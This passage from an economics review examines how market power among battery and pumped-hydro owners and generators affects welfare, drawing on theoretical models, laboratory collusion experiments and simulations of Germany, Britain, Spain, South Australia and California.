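Here p₁ and p₂ are the off-peak and peak prices, and m₁ and m₂ are the markups over marginal cost. Storage buys η units for each unit it sells, and generators offset a fraction r of each storage trade by changing their own output. Storage runs if the first bracket is positive, but its first MWh lowers welfare if the markup term is larger than that bracket. In the example, the formula gives 5 − ½(40 − 25) = −2.50, so welfare falls.

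Storage lowers welfare only under limited conditions. In Sioshansi's linear model, with equally steep demand curves in both hours, storage that loses no energy never lowers welfare. Competition among generators also limits the harm. In the example, a second identical generator would reduce prices to $53.33 and $66.67, where storage could only break even. When marginal cost rises with output, the range of demand conditions in which the first MWh lowers welfare shrinks towards zero as the number of generators grows.

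Sioshansi proves that whenever the first MWh stored lowers welfare, price-taking storage lowers it more than strategic storage does, because it trades more. By withholding, a strategic firm can also raise welfare in cases where price-taking storage would lower it. If consumers in the example would pay 140 − q at the peak, a strategic storage firm would raise welfare by about $3,700, while price-taking storage would lower it by $14,600 because it would keep trading until the price spread disappeared.

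Sioshansi also concludes that storage owned by generators can lower welfare, but one formula behind this result omits generation cost from the owner's profit, and another misstates producers' surplus. With these errors corrected, storage shared equally among identical generators never lowers welfare in the model. A strategic generator that owns storage compares its own production costs in the two hours, not the marked-up prices, so it uses the storage only when that saves generation cost. In the example, it would leave the storage idle.

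That reassurance depends on the generators being identical and owning equal amounts of storage. Germany's are neither.

### German pumped hydro

*Modeling Strategic Electricity Storage* (Schill and Kemfert, 2011) simulates the German electricity market over 13 days in January 2009. Four companies, E.ON, RWE, Vattenfall and EnBW, held more than 80% of Germany's generating capacity. The country had about 6.4 GW of pumped hydro, which could store about 40 GWh and returned 75% of the energy it took in. The model makes 80% of this capacity available for arbitrage.

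Schill and Kemfert keep the amount of storage fixed and vary who owns it. They give it all to an independent firm, a group of small competitive generators, or E.ON, or they divide it among its actual owners. They run each case with price-taking and strategic storage, and with competitive and Cournot generators.

Pumped hydro runs most when every firm is a price-taker. It runs almost as much when its actual owners behave strategically, because no single owner can withhold much. A single strategic owner uses it less, especially if the large generators also behave strategically. Usage is lowest when E.ON owns all the storage and is also a Cournot generator. E.ON has about 18.6 GW of other available capacity in the model. If all of it is running, each €0.10/MWh fall in the peak price costs the company about €1,860 an hour.

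Storage raises off-peak prices and lowers peak prices, which reduces producers' total profit in every case. The table shows the change in this profit, including profit from storage, compared with having no storage.

| Owner and behaviour of storage | Competitive generators (€ million) | Cournot generators (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent firm, price-taking | −17.3 | −10.9 |
| Independent firm, strategic | −13.1 | −8.4 |
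| Small generators acting as one firm, strategic | −16.7 | −10.8 |
| E.ON, price-taking | −17.3 | −9.5 |
| E.ON, strategic | −16.9 | −2.6 |
| Actual owners, price-taking | −17.3 | −11.2 |
| Actual owners, strategic | −18.3 | −11.1 |

Consumers gain more than producers lose in all these cases, so storage raises welfare. With competitive generators, the welfare gain hardly depends on who owns the storage. With Cournot generators, the gain almost disappears if E.ON owns all the storage and behaves strategically. Welfare is then nearly €2 million lower over the 13 days, or about €47 million a year, than if E.ON ran the same storage as a price-taker.

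Welfare falls below the no-storage level in one sensitivity test. Schill and Kemfert assume that a 1% price rise reduces demand by 0.45%. When they lower this to 0.3%, which gives generators more market power, strategic storage owned entirely by E.ON leaves both consumers and society worse off than no storage would. This doesn't happen when they raise the figure to 0.6%.

Ownership was much less concentrated in reality. With the actual owners and Cournot generators, strategic storage produces slightly higher welfare than price-taking storage. A generator that is also charging its reservoirs wants a low price at that moment, so it has less reason to hold back output from its power stations. The owners also face a prisoner's dilemma. They would earn more if they all left their storage idle, but each gains by using its own.

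Schill and Kemfert conclude that strategic pumped hydro was not a relevant source of market power in Germany. In the same model, strategic generation cost society about €1.3 billion a year, far more than the worst storage case in the main runs. The concern is a future in which one large generator acquires most of the storage.

### Four combinations in Britain

In *Electricity storage and market power*, Williams and Green (2022) model competitive and strategic generators, each with price-taking and with strategic storage. Their model of Britain uses demand and weather from 2014 but has 30 GW of wind and 18 GW of solar power. The strategic cases have eight equal Cournot generators and four storage firms that own no power stations. Storage returns 90% of the energy it takes in.

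The table gives annual welfare in millions of pounds, relative to a market with competitive generators and no storage.

| Generators | Storage firms | Without storage | 25 GWh at 5 GW | 50 GWh at 5 GW | 50 GWh at 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Price-taking | 0 | 181 | 201 | 243 |
| Competitive | Strategic | 0 | 167 | 178 | 192 |
| Strategic | Price-taking | −87 | 98 | 118 | 161 |
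| Strategic | Strategic | −87 | 89 | 103 | 125 |

Storage raises welfare in every combination. Doubling power from 5 to 10 GW adds more value than doubling energy capacity from 25 to 50 GWh. Strategic firms leave much of the extra capacity unused. With competitive generators, doubling both power and energy capacity raises annual output by 52% for price-taking storage but only 14% for strategic storage.

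The cost of storage market power grows with the size of the fleet. With competitive generators, it rises from £14 million a year for the smallest fleet to £52 million for the largest, or from 8% to 21% of storage value. With strategic generators, it rises from £9 million to £36 million.

These losses are surprisingly high for four firms, which would lose at most 4% of storage value in the linear model. In the British model, each storage firm assumes that generators will not change their output, so it expects each extra GWh it trades to change the price by £10 per MWh. Competitive generators would respond, so the true effect would be smaller. The firms therefore withhold more than is in their own interest. With the largest fleet, they move 57% of the energy that price-takers would, compared with 80% in the linear model. The British model probably overestimates the cost of storage market power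 where generators are competitive.

Even so, market power among generators reduces welfare more, by £68 million to £87 million a year. Strategic generators also raise average prices by about a quarter and cost consumers about £2.5 billion a year, compared with at most about £150 million for strategic storage. The welfare loss from strategic generation is much smaller than the consumer loss because most of the £2.5 billion becomes profit for conventional and renewable producers. For the largest fleet, the two welfare losses are not very far apart, at £83 million for strategic generation and £52 million for strategic storage, each measured with the other side competitive.

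The British results also show a milder form of the problem in Sioshansi's model. With the smallest fleet, storage profits are about 31% higher when generators are strategic, but the welfare gain from storage is only 2% to 5% higher. Part of the wider price spread comes from generators' markups, so storage profits become a less reliable guide to social value.

None of these welfare figures includes the cost of the storage. At the low end of the 2017 price projection that Williams and Green use, 25 GWh of batteries would cost about £625 million a year. That is more than three times their value for arbitrage, so they would need other benefits to justify their cost. The welfare figures also assume that the carbon price correctly measures the damage from emissions. Emissions rise by less than a million tonnes a year because some energy is lost in storage.

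### Why inflated bids can leave a battery's schedule unchanged

When generators are strategic, storage runs 3% to 14% more in Britain but less in Germany. In the model of Anunrojwong and colleagues, inflated bids raise generation cost but do not change a monopoly battery's schedule.

The difference comes from how generators bid. Each generator in this model chooses one slope for its bid curve and must use it in every hour. Its true marginal cost is proportional to its output, so a steeper bid raises the price by the same percentage in every hour.

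A uniform percentage increase in prices does not change the battery's best schedule. In the earlier market, with prices of 10 + 2q and demand of 20 and 40 GW, inflated bids that raise every price by half change the supply line to 15 + 3q. The battery's profit from any schedule also rises by half, so it still earns the most by moving 5 GWh. True generation cost rises because generators inflate their bids by different amounts, which leads the market operator to use the wrong mix of power stations.

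In Sioshansi's model, generators choose their output separately for each hour, so their percentage markups can differ from hour to hour. In the worked example, the markup is a third of the off-peak price but half of the peak price. This difference makes an otherwise worthless trade profitable. If the percentage were the same in both hours, storage would run only when the difference in marginal costs was large enough to cover the energy lost in storage.

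Anunrojwong and colleagues also assume fixed demand and a battery that loses no energy. Under those assumptions, moving production from a high-output hour to a low-output hour lowers generation cost even if markups vary, as long as the battery doesn't move so much that the low-output hour becomes the high-output one. Their result is a useful check on the battery model, but it doesn't show that storage is harmless in a market where generators can raise their markups at the peak.

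### Contracts that reward congestion

A financial transmission right pays its holder the difference in electricity price between two places. Companies use these contracts to protect themselves against congestion, but a storage owner that holds one may profit from causing congestion. Davoudi and colleagues show that this incentive can push welfare below the no-storage level even if every generator is competitive.

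The smallest example has two hours and two places. A town needs 3 MWh in each hour and can import up to 4 MWh of cheap power along a single line, while local generation is more expensive. One firm owns a lossless 2 MWh battery in the town. Without storage, the price is $3 per MWh in the first hour and $4 in the second, and generation costs $12 in total. The planner would store 0.5 MWh and reduce the cost to $11.75. A monopolist without a transmission right would store 0.25 MWh, which would also reduce the cost slightly.

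Now suppose the monopolist holds a right to the price difference on 4 MWh in the first hour. It fills the battery in that hour, which raises the town's demand to 5 MWh and fills the line, so a local generator has to supply the last MWh. The price in the town rises to $13, while the price at the other end of the line is $4. The monopolist buys 2 MWh at $13 and later sells them at $2, losing $22, but its transmission right pays $36. It makes $14 overall, and generation cost rises to $18, 50% more than without storage.

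The usual guarantee fails because the battery's energy trades no longer have to make a profit. Without the contract, an owner facing a $22 loss would leave the battery idle, but with it the owner accepts the loss because the trades produce a larger payment elsewhere.

A transmission right in the opposite direction would discourage congestion, because its holder would have to pay when the line filled. Davoudi and colleagues prove that harmful cases exist but do not estimate how common they are. They also take the owner's contracts as given. In practice, firms buy these rights at auction, and the price is a sunk cost by the time a firm schedules its battery.

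As without transmission rights, the system operator can remedy this by rejecting schedules that cause unwanted congestion or by capping the storage one firm controls at each location. California already has a simpler cap, which limits a group of small devices to 20 MW if it trades as a single unit across several pricing points.

A second example, with three locations, shows how much the choice of limit matters. The planner would store 50 MWh. Without a transmission right, a monopolist stores 17.5 MWh and welfare is about $100 below the planner's. With one, the monopolist stores 111.7 MWh and the shortfall is about $731. A 60 MWh limit would stop the battery from congesting the line. If the operator also required at least 27.5 MWh, the owner would store exactly that amount and the shortfall would be about $40. With a maximum of 27.5 MWh and no minimum, the owner would return to storing 17.5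 MWh, which ends the harmful overuse but still withholds storage.

Setting such limits requires a detailed model of the network, and the right limits change with demand and available generation. Davoudi and colleagues also argue that market rules should account for a firm's physical trades and financial contracts together. In the two-place example, a regulator that looked only at the energy market would see a battery losing money, which would not look like market power.

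## Who owns storage and how much of it is built

The results so far concern how well owners use a fixed amount of storage. Owners also have to recover the cost of the equipment, largely from the price spread that competition narrows. In the extreme case, a planner with unlimited storage levels prices completely, and the fleet earns nothing from trading. More competition therefore improves the use of existing storage but may discourage firms from building more.

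### How rivalry reduces the income from storage

Competing owners trade more than a cartel would, so their combined profit falls as their number grows, and each owner's profit falls much faster. In the British example from Cruise and colleagues, each owner earns 46% of what a sole owner would when two split the same storage, and 27% when three do. The corresponding figures in the linear model without equipment limits are 44% and 25%.

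When n is large, the combined profit of n firms in the linear model is close to 4/n of a single owner's, so doubling the number of firms roughly halves the profit available to pay for the whole fleet.

New firms usually build new storage rather than taking over existing storage. Cruise and colleagues also prove that if n identical stores are each 2/(n + 1) times the size of a single store, each trades 2/(n + 1) times as much as the single store would at every moment. Three stores of half the size therefore trade 50% more in total. If the limits never bind, each earns a quarter of the single store's profit with half the capacity, so profit per unit of capacity is halved.

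Batteries reduce each other's income even when every owner is a price-taker. In the model of California in *Soaking Up the Sun* (Butters, Dorsey and Gowrisankaran, 2021), annual trading profit per GWh of storage falls from $15.8 million with a tiny fleet to $4.5 million with a 50 GWh fleet.

### How much storage is worth paying for

If storage costs money, a planner would stop building it before prices were level, because the last units would save almost nothing, as in the Danish simulations.

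In the two-hour market with prices of 10 + 2q and demand of 20 and 40 GW, suppose each MWh of storage capacity costs $8 a day. The planner builds until one more MWh would save only $8 a day, so it stops at 8 GWh instead of 10. The fleet then earns a spread of $8 per MWh on 8 GWh, or $64,000 a day, which equals its cost. With a constant cost per MWh, a fleet of the optimal size covers its cost even under the planner's dispatch, and trading profit disappears only if the fleet is larger than that.

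When firms choose their capacity first and compete in quantities afterwards, each builds only what it intends to use, because it has to pay for capacity. Firms therefore withhold by building too little. A firm also can't gain by building extra capacity to make its rivals sell less. The rivals already want to use everything they own, and they would cut back only if the spread became so narrow that the larger firm would also prefer to sell less. Each of n firms therefore builds 1/(n + 1) of the planner's 8 GWh.

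| Firms | Capacity built (GWh) | Spread left ($/MWh) | Daily profit per firm after paying for capacity | Daily welfare gain after paying for capacity | Same, if each firm also has fixed costs of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24 | $64,000 | $96,000 | $92,000 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 18.67 | $28,400 | $113,800 | $105,800 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | $16,000 | $120,000 | $108,000 |
| 7 | 7 | 12 | $4,000 | $126,000 | $98,000 |
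| Planner | 8 | 8 | $0 | $128,000 | $124,000 |

Before fixed costs, n firms again lose 1/(n + 1)² of the possible gain, so a monopolist loses a quarter. This loss is harder to see than in the earlier examples because a regulator would find the monopolist's 4 GWh battery in full use every day.

Owners may not recover their costs if more than 8 GWh of storage is built, for example to meet a government target. A 10 GWh fleet costs $80,000 a day. One owner would earn $100,000 a day from trading it, and two would earn $88,900 together, but three would earn only $75,000 together, which is less than the fleet costs. An 8 GWh fleet can have any number of equal owners, because four or more would use all of it and together earn exactly the $64,000 a day it costs. Cruise and colleagues also link the collapse of profits to an oversupply of storage.

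Demand varies from day to day, so a battery of reasonable size is fully used on some days and partly idle on others. An owner with market power can therefore build too little storage and still withhold some of it on days when less is needed.

### Whether there is a best number of firms

If the only cost is a constant amount per MWh, there is no best number of firms, because each new entrant raises welfare, though by a little less than the one before. Every firm also covers its costs. There can be a finite best number only if each firm bears a cost that doesn't depend on its size, such as a trading desk or forecasting software.

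With fixed costs of $4,000 a day per firm, three firms would maximize welfare in the example, but seven enter because firms keep entering until another would lose money. Before fixed costs, the fourth firm earns $10,240 but raises welfare by only $2,880, since most of its profit comes from trades its rivals would otherwise have made. In this linear model, if n firms would maximize welfare, free entry leads to (n + 1)^(3/2) − 1 firms. Cutting the fixed cost to $500 raises the best number to seven and the number that enter to about 21.

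Too much entry may not trouble a regulator who cares mainly about consumers. In the example, moving from three firms to seven lowers welfare by $10,000 a day but cuts consumers' bills by a further $40,000.

A storage entrant also has to buy energy before it can sell any, and large rivals can affect the price it pays. In *Preemption equilibrium in a storage game*, how all the firms buy energy determines the marginal cost of stored energy. The entrant's first purchase can act like an entry cost that its later sales do not cover. A subsidy equal to the shortfall would keep the entrant in the market, but the government would have to pay it every period forever. There can therefore be too few storage firms as well as too many.

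### Merchants, generators and consumers as owners

The storage firms discussed so far are merchants, which earn money only by trading stored energy. Sioshansi compares them with generators and consumers that own storage. The "consumers" are mainly retailers that buy electricity for many households. Generators in this model sell at marginal cost, so who owns the storage affects only how it is operated.

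With a price of α + βq, each hour has three relevant amounts:

- generation cost: αq + ½βq²
- consumers' bill: αq + βq²
- generators' profit: ½βq²

Generators' profit depends on the square of output, so they earn more from the same total output when it is uneven. In the example, generators earn $2 million when they produce 20 GW in one hour and 40 GW in the other, and $1.8 million when they produce 30 GW in both. A company that owned every power station would therefore never use its storage. When several generators share the market, each bears only part of the loss from flatter prices, so they may use some storage, but still too little.

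A single buyer that served all consumers would use storage to minimise their total bill. It would give the squared term, which flatter output reduces, twice as much weight as the planner does, and give αq the same weight. Energy losses in storage raise total generation, and the buyer would accept too much loss in return for flatter prices. If storage lost no energy, total generation would not change, and the buyer would choose the planner's schedule.

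The table applies Sioshansi's formulas to storage that returns 80% of the energy it takes in, with two equal owners of each type. Demand and the slope of the supply line are the same as before, and only the general price level changes.

| Off-peak and peak price without storage ($/MWh) | Energy the planner sells (GWh) | Value lost with merchants | Value lost with generators | Value lost with consumers |
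|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 90 | 5.37 | 11.1% | 29.8% | 0.1% |
| 100 and 140 | 2.93 | 11.1% | 100% | 11.1% |
| 140 and 180 | 0.98 | 11.1% | 100% | 278% |

Merchants lose the same share in every row because they account for the full cost of wasted energy. Consumers do almost as well as the planner when electricity is cheap. In the last row, where each wasted MWh is expensive, consumers use storage so much that society would be better off without storage.

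In Sioshansi's simulation of Texas in 2005, two merchants lost less than 12% of the possible gains, but results for the other owners varied far more. Two generators never used storage that returned less than 75% of its energy. Two consumers lowered welfare below the no-storage level when efficiency was 74%. They did better than merchants when it was above 92%, a level Sioshansi considered beyond the devices then available.

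Since merchants use storage too little and consumers use it too much, splitting ownership between them can reduce the welfare loss below what it would be if either group owned all of it. For 1,000 MW of storage with an efficiency of 89%, the welfare loss was smallest when the two merchants owned 865 MW and the two consumers owned 135 MW. With five consumers instead of two, and five generators, the best share for consumers was larger, and the best share for generators was still zero.

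Sioshansi concludes that governments should be wary of encouraging either consumers or generators to invest in storage. This caution applies to generators at every realistic efficiency, but it applies less to consumers as batteries lose less energy, because those losses are the only reason consumers overuse storage.

### A dominant producer that also owns the storage

Sioshansi assumes that generators do not take advantage of their size and that the amount of storage is fixed. Andrés-Cerezo and Fabra relax both assumptions in *Storing power* (2023) and find that consumers and society fare worst when one firm has market power in both generation and storage.

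The working-paper version, Fabra and Andrés-Cerezo's *Storing Power* (2020), has one dominant producer and many small ones that sell at marginal cost. The dominant producer owns a share s of every type of power station, so total cost is lowest when it supplies a share s of output. It supplies only s/(1 + s), which raises the price to 1/(1 − s²) times the competitive level. If it owns half the power stations, it supplies a third of output and the price is a third higher. The price rises by the same percentage at every level of demand, so the spread between high and low prices is also a third wider.

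An investor chooses how much storage to build, and then the owners of storage and power stations choose their quantities at the same time. Demand does not respond to price, and storage loses no energy. The table shows the investment result and how much of the original price spread each kind of owner would leave if it had unlimited capacity and the dominant producer owned half the power stations.

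| Owner of the storage | Share of the original spread left | Amount of storage built, compared with the efficient amount |
|---|---|---|
| Many small firms | 0% | Too much |
| Independent monopolist | 60% | Too little in the cases solved |
| Dominant producer | 75% | Too little |

Small storage firms use a given fleet exactly as the planner would, but they build too much storage. They earn the market spread, which includes the producer's markup, so they receive $1.33 for each dollar that an efficient market would pay. If storage becomes more expensive as the fleet grows, free entry adds to the excess, because firms keep entering until the average cost of capacity equals what it earns, even though the last units cost more than the average.

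An independent storage monopolist spreads its purchases and sales over more hours to avoid moving the price too much in any one hour. It can do this even when it fills its storage completely. If no producer had market power, the monopolist would leave half the price spread in place, as in the linear model. A dominant producer makes prices respond more sharply to storage trades, so the monopolist trades more cautiously.

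The monopolist's investment depends on two opposing effects. The monopolist uses its storage cautiously, which makes extra capacity less valuable. The dominant producer reduces its output when storage sells more, which supports the price and makes extra capacity more valuable. Fabra and Andrés-Cerezo prove that the monopolist builds too little if no producer has market power. They prove the same result with a dominant producer when demand is spread evenly between its lowest and highest levels and the marginal cost of storage rises in proportion to capacity.

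When the dominant producer owns the storage, a lower peak price also reduces the revenue of its power stations, so it withholds more generation at the peak. In low-demand hours, it may buy more electricity for its storage than its own power stations produce. It then gains from a low price, so it keeps its power stations running even when the price is below their marginal cost.

A dominant producer that owns storage uses it to level its own output, which minimises its costs but leaves the small producers to meet every change in demand. It also invests too little, because it counts only the savings at its own power stations. These savings shrink as it withholds more generation, so a larger dominant producer builds less storage. Small storage firms, by contrast, build more when the dominant producer is larger.

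The ranking of the two monopolies is less general than the ranking of either against small firms. Joint ownership of storage and generation is worse than an independent storage monopoly if the fleet is larger than the independent monopolist would use, or if demand is spread evenly over its range. With a smaller fleet and other demand patterns, it could be better. A joint owner concentrates its storage trades more than the independent monopolist does, which partly offsets the harm from withholding more generation.

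Fabra and Andrés-Cerezo suggest that a regulator could auction the right amount of storage and let only small firms bid. This would prevent overbuilding and keep storage with small owners, who use it efficiently, but it would not remove the dominant producer's markup on generation.

### Spain with its 2030 power stations

The working paper also simulates the Spanish market for every hour of a year, using the power stations planned for 2030, when renewables were due to supply 74% of electricity. Storage returns 85% of the energy it takes in and completes a full cycle within each day. Generators either bid their costs or bid strategically. Either a planner or small competing firms run the storage, so the simulation does not test what a storage monopolist or a dominant producer would do.

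The marginal value of storage is almost the same under the planner and under small firms, especially when there is a lot of storage. Fabra and Andrés-Cerezo suggest that abundant renewable power leaves generators little room to raise prices. When there is less storage, strategic bidding makes another MWh of storage more valuable to its owner than to society, which is consistent with the overbuilding that the theory predicts.

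Adding 10 GWh of storage lowers generation cost but slightly raises the average price consumers pay:

| Generators | Average price without storage (€/MWh) | Average price with 10 GWh (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 17.25 | 17.67 |
| Strategic | 21.65 | 21.88 |

In the two-hour model, cheap hours are always hours of low consumption, so storage always cuts bills. In Spain, solar power can make electricity cheap when consumption is high. Storage can then raise bills, because operators push up the price in those hours and have to buy more energy than they later sell to cover storage losses. Cruise and colleagues show that consumers can also lose if the price responds more sharply to purchases in cheap hours than to sales in expensive ones.

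In the simulation, trading income falls far short of the cost of storage. Another MWh of capacity is worth at most €24 per MWh stored, against a cost of about €150. With the 2017 power stations, its value is negative because gas and other conventional plants almost always set the price and the price spread is too small to cover the energy losses.

The €150 figure also dates from 2017, and batteries have become much cheaper since, so the comparison is a poor guide to investment now. It does illustrate a limit on what competition policy can achieve, because storage that costs far more than it earns from trading will become profitable only with lower costs or other income, whoever owns it.

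### Storage built to profit from generators' markups

When generators have market power, private firms can also build storage that makes society worse off. *Merchant Storage Investment in a Restructured Electricity Industry* (Siddiqui, Sioshansi and Conejo, 2019) compares a merchant storage owner with one that maximises welfare. In the model, a single owner chooses its storage capacity first and then trades alongside identical generators in a Cournot game.

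When there is little competition among generators, the merchant builds less storage than the welfare maximiser. The welfare maximiser wants a large fleet to counter the generators' withholding, while the merchant prefers to keep the wide price spread that withholding creates. The merchant builds more when generators are more competitive, and with enough competition its investment leaves society worse off than having no storage.

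In the main version of the model, generators can produce any amount at the same constant unit cost. Moving production between hours therefore saves no generation cost, and storage helps only by giving consumers more electricity at the peak. With N generators, each MWh that storage sells leads them to cut output by N/(N + 1) MWh. If storage loses no energy, society gains only 1/(N + 1) of the price spread, which is half with one generator and a tenth with nine. The merchant earns the whole spread and bases its spending on capacity on that, so it can easily spend more than society gains.

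In the earlier two-hour example with a strategic generator, storage reduced welfare by wasting energy. Here even storage that loses no energy can reduce welfare, because building it uses resources. This loss would not occur under perfect competition among generators, since the price would be the same in both hours and nobody would build storage to trade between them. If marginal cost rises with output, the earlier guarantee for competitive generators also rules out the loss, provided the owner's trading income covers its capital costs.

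Siddiqui and colleagues propose a charge on the change in generation between the off-peak and peak hours. It penalises both the generators and the storage owner for keeping generation in the two hours far apart. At the right level, the charge leads a merchant storage owner to build as much storage as a welfare-maximising owner would. In some of their numerical examples, welfare exceeds what a welfare-maximising owner achieves without the charge, because the charge also limits withholding by generators.

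*Utility-Scale Energy Storage in an Imperfectly Competitive Power Sector* (2019) compares every combination of storage sizes and locations in the network of its Western European case study. Its results suggest that how much storage is built, where it is built and how profitable it is depend more on whether generators have market power than on whether the investor maximises profit or welfare. Investment is largest when a welfare maximiser builds storage in a perfectly competitive market. When generators have market power, investors may build nothing or choose locations other than the socially best ones, so a regulator that only replaced a private storage owner with a public one could still end up with too little storage in the wrong places.

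## Laboratory markets and the observed behaviour of batteries

The Cournot model assumes that each storage operator maximises its own profit without cooperating with its rivals. In laboratory markets, four or more sellers usually compete at least as hard as the model predicts, but two sellers who meet repeatedly sometimes learn to act together like a monopolist. Data from electricity markets are harder to interpret, because an operator saving energy for a possible shortage can submit the same bids as one trying to raise the price.

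### Cournot markets in the laboratory

In a Cournot experiment, each participant acts as a firm and chooses how much of a product to sell. A computer sets the price, which falls as total output rises, and participants who make more profit take home more money. Researchers can measure behaviour by dividing actual output by the Nash prediction. A ratio below 1 means sellers hold back more than predicted, and a ratio above 1 means they compete harder.

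Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five sellers. Pairs of sellers sometimes colluded, producing less than the Nash quantity. Markets with three sellers produced about the Nash quantity, and markets with four or five produced at least that much. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the published results with experiments on 368 new participants. They found that tacit collusion (cooperation without an explicit agreement) declines when the number of sellers rises from two to three, and again from three to four.

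In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) repeated the comparison with 18 two-seller markets and 15 four-seller markets. The price was 81 minus total output, each unit cost 1 to produce, and the same sellers met for 20 rounds. Pairs produced 102% of the Nash quantity on average, while groups of four produced 130%.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas then tested whether the number of sellers matters in itself. Adding sellers to an ordinary Cournot market also makes collusion less attractive compared with cheating on it. In a second set of markets, they therefore adjusted how strongly rivals' output affected each seller's price, so that these incentives stayed the same with two, three or four sellers. Average output in these markets was 98% to 100% of the Nash quantity, whatever the number of sellers. The ordinary version is the better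 guide to storage, because dividing a fleet among more owners changes their incentives as well as their number.

Twenty rounds may be too few for sellers to learn to cooperate. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) ran twelve markets, six with two sellers and six with four, for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Participants did not know the demand curve, but after each round they saw every seller's output and profit. On average, pairs produced 113% of the Nash quantity at the start and 89% at the end. Three of the six pairs settled at the output that maximised their joint profit, while the other three stayed near the Nash quantity. None of the four-seller markets became permanently collusive.

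The table applies these ratios to the linear storage model.

| Source of the output figure | Sellers | Output relative to Nash | Storage value lost at that output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash prediction | 2 | 1.00 | 11.1% |
| Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 20 rounds | 2 | 1.02 | 10.2% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, last 400 rounds | 2 | 0.89 | 16.7% |
| Nash prediction | 4 | 1.00 | 4.0% |
| Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 20 rounds | 4 | 1.30 | 0.2% |
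| Oechssler and colleagues, last 400 rounds | 4 | 1.12 | 1.0% |

The 0.2% figure is probably too optimistic. Four storage firms that traded 130% of the Nash quantity would move more energy than the planner would and sell it for less than they paid. A laboratory participant may trade at a loss for 20 rounds, but a company would notice the losses in its trading accounts.

### What repeated play could add to the loss

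None of these experiments studied a storage market. The participants produce a good at a constant cost, whereas a storage operator has to buy energy before it can sell any, can trade only as much as its equipment allows, and faces demand that changes from hour to hour. These differences could make collusion harder, because an operator that sees its rival sell little in the evening cannot easily tell whether the rival is cooperating, has run out of charge or expects a higher price later.

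On the other hand, storage operators meet the same rivals every day and have far more practice than laboratory participants. In a market that trades every five minutes, 1,200 rounds take just over four days, but they take more than three years if operators learn only from one daily cycle to the next.

If two equal operators learned to act as a monopolist, the loss in the linear model would rise from 11.1% of storage value to 25%. In the two-market simulations fitted to 2024 data, the loss would rise from 4.5% to 15.0% in California and from 8.3% to 21.1% in Texas. If half the pairs colluded, as in the long experiment, the average loss in the linear model would be about 18%.

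The harm from collusion also depends on fleet size. In the earlier two-hour example, collusion between two equal owners does no damage until the fleet exceeds 5 GWh. At 6 GWh it would waste 10.7% of storage value, while competing owners would waste nothing.

### A battery in South Australia

*Economics of Grid-Scale Energy Storage in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Karaduman, 2021) estimates how a battery would have operated in South Australia between July 2016 and December 2017. The state got about half its electricity from wind and sun and the rest from gas, and its prices were among the most variable in the world. The simulated battery can deliver 30 MW for four hours and returns 85% of the energy it takes in.

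The model sorts days into 16 types according to the demand and wind forecasts that firms saw when they bid, and uses power stations' actual bids for each type. When the battery smooths demand on a volatile day, the model assumes that power stations bid as they did on naturally smoother days. It recalculates the battery's best schedule and the power stations' bids until neither changes. Karaduman does not prove that this outcome is unique, but the procedure converged in this dataset.

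The results show that even a small battery can reduce its own earnings by moving prices. The battery's power is only about 5% of the state's average flexible generation of 600 MW. It would earn about A$23,300 a year per MWh of capacity if its trades did not affect prices, but only A$12,400 when their effect is included. Power stations also bid more aggressively when the battery is present, which reduces its earnings further, to A$11,200. The battery would cost about A$25,300 a year per MWh, so a forecast that ignored the price effect would make a heavily loss-making investment look close to breaking even.

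Karaduman compares storage owned by a monopolist, by many competing price-takers, and by consumers who use it to minimise what they pay for electricity. The battery costs A$3.03 million a year in each case.

| Who runs the battery | Revenue (A$ million a year) | Consumers' gain (A$ million a year) | Generation cost saved (A$ million a year) | Change in CO₂ (tonnes a year) | Full cycles a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
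| Monopolist | 1.34 | 3.25 | 1.54 | −3,120 | 529 |
| Competitive storage | 1.06 | 3.56 | 1.77 | −2,640 | 820 |
| Consumers | 0.59 | 5.45 | 2.21 | +1,610 | 1,120 |

The monopolist saves 13% less generation cost than competitive storage. Power stations mark up their prices, so competitive storage is not the planner benchmark here either. A planner running the same battery could save at least as much as consumers do. The monopolist therefore loses at least 30% of storage value, and competitive storage loses at least 20%. More competition among storage operators would close only part of the gap, because they would still respond to distorted prices.

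Consumer ownership does better in South Australia than in Sioshansi's theory, where consumers overuse storage. Consumers there also cycle the battery heavily, and the extra energy losses raise emissions. But their trades counteract the power stations' markups, and generation cost still falls by more than under the other owners.

Karaduman concludes that too little storage gets built, because a monopolist's battery would lose A$1.69 million a year even though consumers would gain more than the battery costs. That conclusion depends on whose gains are counted, because most of the consumers' gain is money that power stations lose. Renewable generators alone lose A$1.70 million a year in revenue. The saving in generation cost, which is the welfare gain when demand is inelastic, is only A$1.54 million a year. On that measure, building the battery would lose society A$1.49 million a year. Avoided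 emissions would offset this loss only if avoiding a tonne of CO₂ were worth about A$480.

The case for support is stronger with more wind power. If South Australia had twice as much, a monopolist's battery would save A$3.12 million a year in generation costs, slightly more than the battery costs. The owner would earn only A$2.75 million, so a private investor would not build it.

Karaduman checked the model against the Hornsdale Power Reserve, a large battery that opened in the state shortly after the period studied. The model predicts 529 cycles a year, and Hornsdale completed 616 in 2018. With prices capped at A$1,000 per MWh, Hornsdale would have earned A$1.52 million from trading energy, compared with the model's A$1.34 million. At actual prices it earned A$2.43 million, so more than a third of its trading revenue came from the part of prices above A$1,000, which the main simulations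 leave out. Prices exceeded that level only 0.4% of the time.

### Monopoly and duopoly checks in California

Butters and colleagues use Californian data from 2016–2019 to simulate battery fleets much larger than the one that existed then. They estimate how the price depends on how much power stations are producing now and were producing just before, since a station already running can increase output more cheaply. They then simulate decisions to charge or discharge every five minutes, using only information a real operator would have had.

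Most of the results assume that batteries are price-takers. A further case, in which a monopolist runs the whole fleet, tests the effect of market power. The table gives the consumption-weighted average wholesale price, which was $35.92 per MWh without batteries.

| Fleet size (MWh) | Price with competitive batteries ($/MWh) | Price with a monopolist ($/MWh) | Share of the price cut lost under monopoly |
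|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.90 | 34.04 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 32.70 | 33.06 | 11% |
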